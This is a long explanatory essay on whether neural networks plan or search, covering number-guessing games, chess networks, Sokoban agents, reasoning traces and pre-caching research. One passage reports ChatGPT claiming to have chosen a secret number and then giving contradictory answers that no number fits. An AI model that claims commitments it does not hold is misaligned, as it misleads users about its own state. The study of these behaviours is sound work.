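Each game is consistent on its own and gives the same answers when repeated, but the games are incompatible with one another. The text and the model's activations were identical in all three until the first question. If those activations had already represented a choice of 7, the first game could not have ended at 2. The weights determine the answers to every possible series of questions here, even though the model never chose a number.

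One participant in the thread called the question unscientific, because neither side could be proved right as long as the answers remained consistent. This is true of a single game. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a related game in which a player guesses a five-digit number, and it lasted 5.92 guesses on average whether the host had a real secret or drew consistent answers at random. But an experimenter can test the question by copying the conversation at "Ready" and asking different questions in each copy, as in the table.

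*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about games like these. Suppose two secrets both fit the conversation so far, but the next question needs a different answer for each. An agent that sees only the public conversation is equally likely to say yes whichever secret is real, so it can't be right in both cases.

The proof assumes that either secret could have been the real one, so it doesn't apply to a model that always settles on 7 when it sees this prompt. The text would determine that model's secret, the model could read it from the cache at every later token, and all its answers could be consistent. The theorem therefore rules out a choice that could have gone differently after the same text, but not a hidden representation of a number.

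### Experiments with hidden choices

Experiments can test whether real models settle on a number in this way. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, first titled *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. Every conversation contained the same request to think of a number from 1 to 10 and the same acknowledgement that the model had done so, followed by a question about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" The team ran each of the ten questions 200 times in separate conversations. If a model picks a number before it gets the question, and then answers honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1.

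Eleven of the models scored below 0.05, meaning they denied almost every number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, apparently close to the ideal, but its answers were spread out. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Since the conversations were identical up to the question, a stored number would have been the same every time, and nearly all the yeses should have gone to one number. At a low temperature, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, which looks more like a settled habit. But the model's score depended heavily on the range. When the range was 1 to 2, it denied both numbers. When the range was 1 to 3, its yes rates added up to 2.18, so it must often have been ready to accept more than one number.

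Huang and colleagues also had two models pretend to have chosen one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the missing memory, but their control tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still completed only 27.5% of its games. Most of these failures must come from mistakes in answering, because the object was named in the text.

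A third test used a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence and follows instructions to move, remove and set aside some of them. If it does this correctly, the last number remaining matches the one set aside. Most models that answered directly got this right in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150 trials, and o3-mini in 145. These two models didn't need to remember anything, since they could make up four numbers at the end and work through the trick in writing.

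The reasoning models in the number game scored from about 0 to 0.64. We can infer little from these scores about what they could do with a hidden scratchpad, because the fixed acknowledgement left them no earlier reasoning in which to record a number. Baldelli and colleagues tested this directly by playing hangman with two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3. After four turns they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five candidates that all fitted the game, including the word revealed in the first copy. A model passed if it accepted only that word. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the program discarded their private reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning.

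Writing the secret down doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly told the user that the number was lower than 60. When the user then guessed 42, it replied "lower" again.

Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many commercial services discard reasoning between turns, but newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers keep it. In November 2026 they used a program to play five guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode, whose treatment of reasoning is undocumented. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a five-digit number, but by the seventh turn no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685. When the program guessed that number, ChatGPT said just two digits were right, and it later named 34785, which contradicted five of its seven answers.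 Five games on one account are a small sample, but they show that the failure still occurs in current products.

Asking a model to reveal a secret is a poor test of whether it had already chosen one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game that uses greedy decoding until the user asks for the secret number and samples only the final answer. If repeated games give different numbers, the difference must come from that last step, because the model's state was identical until then. Shkolnikov also objects to tests like the one in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), which interrupts a game of twenty questions to ask for the chosen word. The request adds new text, so a changing answer may show only what the model favours at that moment, not that an earlier choice has drifted.

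### Why a rhyme is different

The LessWrong commenter also asked what would happen if ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers. Another participant replied that at temperature zero, ChatGPT would then have chosen a number at "Ready". In one sense this is right, since the prompt would determine the rest of the conversation, including any number ChatGPT revealed. But the activations at "Ready" might still contain nothing about that number, which could emerge one question at a time.

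One of Anthropic's rhyming examples begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The sound and subject of that line favour a few endings for the next one, such as "rabbit". A model can work out these candidates from the text, and the causal mask ensures that they stay the same as the line grows. Later tokens can read them from the cache, or a program without a cache can recompute them with the same result. The request to think of a number, by contrast, gives no reason to prefer 4 to 9, so a model has nothing to work out unless training has given it a preference. The failures in the number games are therefore not evidence that a model can't hold a rhyme word in its activations while it writes the line.

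## Does a transformer search?

Some sceptics, such as cgdl, take planning to mean search, in which a program evaluates several possible continuations and chooses one based on the results, as minimax does in noughts and crosses. On that view, a model that keeps a rhyme word in its key–value cache is planning only if it also compares alternatives before committing to one.

The computation needed to compare alternatives grows quickly with the number of moves considered ahead. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so there are about 30 lines of play one ply (one move by one player) deep, 900 two plies deep and 27,000 three plies deep. At eight plies there are about 656 billion. GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or 175 billion in total, which is too few for even one multiplication per eight-ply line.

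Chess programs save work by pruning. If one reply refutes a move, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. With the standard method, alpha–beta pruning, a program that always tried the best move first would evaluate only 929 of the 27,000 lines. But pruning works in sequence, because the result of one line determines whether the next is worth examining. A forward pass can work on many lines at once, but any step that uses an earlier result needs a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed, however hard the position is. GPT-3, for example, has 96 blocks of layers.

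### What one forward pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, makes this limit precise for inputs of any length. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose numbers gain digits only slowly as the input grows, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems using gates that take majority votes. Such circuits can multiply large numbers or sort a long list, because these jobs split into parts that can run at the same time.

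Evaluating a game tree seems harder to split up. Suppose every finished game is a win or a loss. On the program's turn, a position is winning if at least one move leads to a win, which is a logical OR. On the opponent's turn, it is winning only if every move leads to a win for the program, which is an AND. Minimax therefore evaluates a nested formula of ANDs and ORs, which is one of the hardest problems in the class NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no fixed stack of layers can evaluate such trees correctly at every depth, even when the prompt lists all the final outcomes. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but no proof is publicly known.

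Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess takes exponential time if the board can be any size. A forward pass takes far less, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers could play perfectly on all such boards. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but theorems of this kind are about inputs that can grow without end. An ordinary chessboard has 64 squares, and a large enough network could in principle look a few plies ahead on it. Experiments are needed to find out how much search real networks fit into their layers.

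### Learning from a chess engine's answers

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a transformer could play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, search for up to 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 8,864 days to compute one at a time.

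The team then trained transformers to predict the estimates. The largest had 16 layers and 270 million weights. It received a description of the board and one possible move, and produced a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, a small program ran the network once for every legal move and played the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

This system solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in the training data, so the network couldn't have memorised most of the answers. In fast games on Lichess, the system reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the rating against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because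 online ratings run higher than tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

*Amortised planning* means training a network on search results so that each later decision takes only a quick calculation instead of a search. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method. Their results don't establish this, because they measured the network's answers and not how it reached them. A network that evaluates positions very well might give similar estimates without following any line of play. The comparison between moves also took place outside the network, in the program that ran it about 30 times per position.

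The number of layers affected how many puzzles the networks solved. In a test that kept the number of weights constant, networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, one with 16 layers solved 81.3%, and one with 32 layers solved 79.5%. Extra layers would help both a network that works through moves step by step and one that builds up a complicated judgement.

One weakness suggests that the network had no settled plan. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so they provided no basis for preferring a mate in three to a mate in five. The network could start on one mate and switch to another, and it sometimes failed to win a won game. To deal with this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave all five more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's estimates confirmed this.

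### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on promising lines than on poor ones. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network learns to predict how often the search visits each move, so this is also amortised planning. Ruoss and colleagues rated Leela at 2858 when it searched 400 simulated continuations per move, and at 2292 when it played the network's preferred move without searching.

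*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other. The paper uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

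To test this, the team used activation patching. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. Patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

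The researchers also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries the information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, such as from h4 to g6. When they set that single attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 values together had much less effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In longer puzzles, stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

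Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the destination of the player's second move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone shows only that the information is present, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which search would require.

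### Does Leela's network compare lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the activations at the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if each first move is rated by what it leads to. Cruz also found information about moves up to seven plies into a line, though it was faint at that depth. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

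A newer Leela network seems to handle its candidate moves largely separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the network's computation into features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features. When the network strongly preferred one move, they shared 1.63%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. A network with few layers would have to compare moves in parallel if it compared them at all, but separate features don't show that it works out what each move would lead to.

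In one position from the same study, White could give checkmate in one move, which even a one-ply search would have found. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. When the researchers switched off a feature for White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the older network often discards correct answers. They cancelled the contribution of later layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each stage, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported. But the later layers tended to favour safer moves, and most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers steered layer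 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen correctly. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two, which a full three-ply search would always find. Minimax puts a forced win above everything else, but in Leela's network look-ahead is one influence on the move, and a learned preference for safety can outweigh it.

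Accuracy also falls as the solution gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network on positions with a forced checkmate, using one forward pass per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the mate available, so longer puzzles gave the network more chances to fail. Dividing the accuracy at each length by the accuracy for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network found the first move.

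| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The estimate assumes that what remains after the first move is as hard as a typical shorter puzzle, but the drop to 75.2% is too large for the extra moves alone to explain. It is consistent with look-ahead that weakens with distance, although longer mates may also resemble the training data less. Puzzle scores are also an incomplete measure of chess skill. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the network on puzzles alone, its score on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points.

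### Search in Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence that a network can learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained networks to play by rewarding success, without giving them a search program or an explicit model of the game.

The Sokoban networks are recurrent. Each runs its three layers three times before every move and carries a rewritable state from move to move. An ordinary transformer can't do this within a forward pass, so the Sokoban results aren't direct evidence about transformers, but they do show what ordinary training can produce in a network with fixed weights.

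Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, it extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

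The team also changed the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and added activations that favoured the long one. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the added activations were random. In 200 other levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% with random activations.

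*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. The researchers identified 59 that store the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, whereas doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

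The weights that connect these channels extend a route one square at a time. If the route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and cancel its last few steps. This form of backtracking allows another route to take over. The researchers had trained the network on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making these weights 1.4 times stronger. In a summary of their Sokoban research for the institute FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance and that changing the plan changes the actions. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

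Such a network generates routes, drops those that fail and acts on what is left, so it searches even by a strict definition. Its weights stay fixed while it searches, as a transformer's do. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, which is closer to a transformer because it has a fixed stack of layers and no recurrence.

### Does amortised planning count as planning?

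The recurrent Sokoban networks work out a plan while they play. With amortised planning, much of the work is done before play begins. A sceptic could say that only Stockfish planned, and that the network just repeats Stockfish's evaluations, like the table that stores the minimax program's moves at noughts and crosses.

The comparison with a table is inexact, because a table has no answer for a position that nobody has entered in it. The chess networks handle positions that no one searched during training, so they must be computing something from the position itself. But they could be computing a judgement rather than a plan, just as an experienced player may recognise at a glance that a position is winning without having a particular continuation in mind.

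"Amortised planning" describes how a network acquired its skill, and networks trained this way may work quite differently from one another inside. If a plan is a representation of a later outcome that shapes the steps leading to it, Leela's network has one in many of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied. For example, its activations for the rook's later move to h4 help cause the knight's move to g6. Nobody has shown the same for the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues, and its tendency to switch between possible checkmates is evidence against its having such a plan.

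The evidence is mixed on whether Leela's network meets cgdl's stricter standard, which requires search. Cruz's experiments suggest that it compares two continuations within a single pass. But no one has found it systematically trying lines, scoring them and rejecting the worse ones, and the checkmates it misses suggest that it doesn't. The premise that a transformer doesn't search is therefore roughly right about one forward pass if search means something like minimax, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing in the pass depends on where a move might lead.

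### Searching in written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use more than one forward pass on a problem. Suppose it is playing a game and writes that move A would let its opponent win, so it should consider move B instead. Each pass still produces one token, but later passes can attend to the rejected move and the reason for rejecting it. The model can therefore use the text as working memory to try alternatives and drop them, although it can't erase what it has written.

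Writing also gets around the limit on layers. Results from the top of the network return to the bottom as new tokens, so the number of steps that can build on one another grows with the length of the reasoning. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, slightly modified transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Evaluating a game tree written out in the prompt is one of them. The "no search" premise is therefore not true of the model and its text together, although each pass works as it did before.

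Models with this ability may not use it well. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which 27 language models played four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers analysed 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from the 14 models that revealed theirs in full. They had GPT-5 turn each piece into a tree. Every move that the model considered for itself became a branch, the replies it expected became branches of that branch, and so on. They told GPT-5 to include only moves named in the text, and its trees closely matched those that people made for a sample.

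The trees show that the models search and that searching helps them win. Models that considered more moves won more often, including within the same model family. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played at two reasoning-effort settings with the same weights, and it produced larger trees and won more games at the higher setting. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because only the amount of reasoning changed.

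Models did better when they considered more first moves, but among models that considered the same number, those that looked further ahead did no better. The models' deepest line averaged 1.78 plies, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research estimated that humans look 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game, though it inferred this from their moves rather than from written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues then investigated how the models used their trees. They scored positions with a simple formula that counts features such as three pieces in a row, and compared several ways of turning the scores into a choice. A full-tree rule scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards by minimax. A myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper. A third rule mixes the two, with a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much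 the deeper positions count:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (minimax value of the positions that follow s)

Here h(s) is the score of position s itself. Suppose move A leads to a position with a score of 5, but the expected reply reduces this to −2. Move B leads to a position with a score of 3, which the expected reply reduces to 2. The myopic rule chooses A because 5 is more than 3, and the full-tree rule chooses B because 2 is more than −2. The mixed rule scores A as 5 − 7γ and B as 3 − γ, so it chooses A when γ is less than one third.

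The myopic rule predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The γ that best fit each model's moves was close to zero in every case. The models wrote down what might happen several moves later, but this did not appear to affect the moves they chose.

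To test this directly, the researchers removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had the models choose again. Deleting the closing paragraphs, which announced the decision, changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting everything else about the chosen move changed it on 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns for the three models. As a check, the researchers instead deleted the longest discussion of a rejected move, which changed the choice on at most 1.2% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate effects, the three models' rates fell to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis reduced these rates by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

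The written reasoning clearly affects the choice. But with all discussion of the chosen move removed, the models still made the same move on about 40% to 68% of turns, so the board and the rest of the reasoning were often enough. The test also can't show that the deeper analysis was useless when the model wrote it. A model might look three moves ahead, find a win and then write that its first move is strong. If that verdict is in a paragraph about the first move, restoring the paragraph also restores what the model learned from looking ahead. The evidence from the myopic rule's success doesn't have this weakness, but it holds only if a simple formula is a fair guide to what the models value.

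These results describe one small game and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Even the myopic models searched by the ordinary definition, since they listed possible moves, evaluated them and chose one. Listing more moves also helped. Transformers that write out their search can go deeper than the shallow search Chen and colleagues found. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025), John Schultz and colleagues trained a language model to write out a search tree for a board game and then choose a move from it. The model played substantially better with the tree than without it.

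## Does training store plans, or a way of forming them?

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, and the Sokoban networks learned from rewards for solving levels. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token in texts that people have written. This can teach them something about where a text is going, as well as what usually comes next, because the best prediction of the next word can depend on a word that comes later.

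### Predicting "a" or "an"

The debate over Benzon's stories introduced the chain rule, P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To apply it to the choice of an article, suppose a story about a zoo has reached "The next animal we saw was" and the sentence has only four possible endings: "a tiger" (probability 0.45), "a zebra" (0.15), "an elephant" (0.30) and "an otter" (0.10). The correct probability of "an" is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. After "an", the correct probability of "elephant" is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Multiplying the two gives 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, the probability of "an elephant".

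Now suppose a trunk showing above the wall appeared earlier in the story. This might raise the probability of "an elephant" to 0.93 and lower that of "an otter" to 0.01, so the correct probability of "an" becomes 0.94. A model that relies only on "a" being much more common than "an" might still give "an" a probability of 0.15. Training scores each prediction with a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If the next word is "an", a model that gave it the correct probability has a loss of 0.06, and the other model has a loss of 1.90. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it favors any mechanism that makes the choice of article depend on the noun to come.

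That mechanism might represent "elephant" and use it to make "an" more likely, as Olah said Claude does with "astronomer", or it might connect "trunk" directly to "an" in sentences of this kind, without representing the noun. Both methods can give 0.94, and the chain rule holds for both, so only experiments inside a model, such as those on Qwen3's choice of articles, can show whether it represents a goal.

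In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) also warn that training might never teach a model to plan. The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor can match any distribution of texts, but not that training will find it. This concerns them more than the familiar complaint that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, it has about an 87% chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it could have learned a good plan and still make mistakes in carrying it out.

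### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

During training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once and has a loss at every position. A method called backpropagation then works out how each weight should change to reduce these losses. When the model predicts "an", it reads the keys and values it computed at "trunk", so a poor prediction of "an" also changes how the network processes "trunk". If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the total training signal is:

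Σᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Training adjusts the network so that each position predicts its own next token and also computes results that help at later positions. "Next-token prediction" therefore describes the model's outputs accurately, but what the network learns to compute at one position also depends on its errors at later positions during training.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much this second signal matters. Earlier studies had found that a model's activations at one token carry some information about tokens several places ahead. One explanation is pre-caching, in which the model computes in advance what is useful only for later tokens. The alternative, which Wu and colleagues call *breadcrumbs*, is that the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later as well.

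*Myopic training* separates pre-caching from breadcrumbs by removing the second sum. Later positions can still read the results from earlier ones, but their errors no longer change how the network computes those results. A myopic model can therefore leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The *myopia gap* is how much higher its loss is than an ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task that makes pre-caching useful. At each position, the network gets a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. The toss determines the correct output, which is usually x but, with probability p, is the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) as each number arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it saves a two-layer network from computing ten sines at once later.

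| | p = 1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with myopic training | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Loss with ordinary training | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |

The losses are divided by p to make them comparable, and a network that always answers zero would score 1.26. Probes detected sin(10x) in the ordinary networks' activations after the first layer, at the position where x was the input. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine, but the network still learned to compute it.

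The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. A third version, which couldn't read earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text. The team also trained a model to focus entirely on the next token while reading the ordinary model's results for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02.

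Wu and colleagues then tested eight models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the myopia gap grew with size. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small language models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights. The Pythia result is less clear-cut than the GPT-2 one because the Pythia models had ordinary training before the myopic training began. They may have kept some pre-cached features, or they may have done worse partly because the training method changed.

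### Later evidence on pre-caching

Factors other than model size also affect the gap between ordinary and myopic training. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained very small models on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the original story a passage came. A model would need this kind of information to follow Benzon's five-part outline, but it could track its position in a story without representing the ending.

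Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights. They switched off its features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Separately, they trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations at one position. The map relied less on features that mainly affect later tokens than on features that help with the next token. If pre-caching explained the model's ability to look ahead, the opposite should have been true. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

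The result makes it harder to treat every successful prediction of a later word as evidence of a plan. But it is an average over ordinary text, where the model may seldom need to plan, so it could hide a mechanism used mainly for rhymes. A linear map can also miss information that identifies a particular word only after later layers process it.

Preparing for later tokens seems to compete with predicting the next one. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra step after every token, so that the network could prepare information for later at one step and make its prediction at the other. In models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.68 billion weights, this reduced the loss by 0.042 to 0.068. Much of the gain came from the extra computation. A version that had the same extra step but did both jobs there had a loss only about 0.02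 higher than the version that separated them, at every size. This is close to the difference in loss that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2.

### Shortcuts in the path-star task

Even if training can reward foresight, it may reward something simpler first. Bachmann and Nagarajan's example is the path-star task, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central point. A small version has two arms:

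```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 2 → 8
```

The prompt lists the links in random order, for example 5–2, 3–9, 7–5, 9–4, 7–3 and 2–8, then gives 7 as the start and 4 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. Every problem has new random numbers, so the model can't memorise the routes.

The only real choice is between 3 and 5, and an easy way to make it is to work backwards from 4. The link into 4 comes from 9, the link into 9 comes from 3, and 3 is next to the start. But training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 9, its input already includes "7, 3", so it only needs to find the link that begins with 3 and copy the other end. It can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

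The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. Once the model predicts the later numbers perfectly, they produce almost no loss, so it learns almost nothing more from them. It has to learn the whole backward route from the loss on a single token, and getting part of the method right doesn't help, because one wrong step leads to the wrong arm or nowhere. If there were ten plausible operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

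Their experiments matched this account. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right arm no more often than chance, about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. This happened with transformers, including a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, a recurrent design. When the researchers supplied a wrong first number, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end.

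Two changes to training show that the difficulty doesn't come from the architecture. When the models learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. When the researchers instead replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, most models failed to learn even the training examples, but some solved the easier graphs and learned the numbers nearest the goal first.

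Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses a similar problem. A novel may describe a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author has to think of the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the preceding pages. It might then learn to invent conflicts at random and force an ending onto them. They did not test this conjecture.

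### How general is the failure?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the broader claim about next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund confirmed that a small transformer fails even on graphs with nine points, but found several minor changes that let it learn. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier tokens during training. The model then sometimes has to trace part of the route from the goal, and these shorter problems teach it steps it can use for the first choice. Another was to list each arm's links in order, interleaved with those of the other arms. This leaves the shortcut in place, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. None of the methods worked reliably as the graphs grew.

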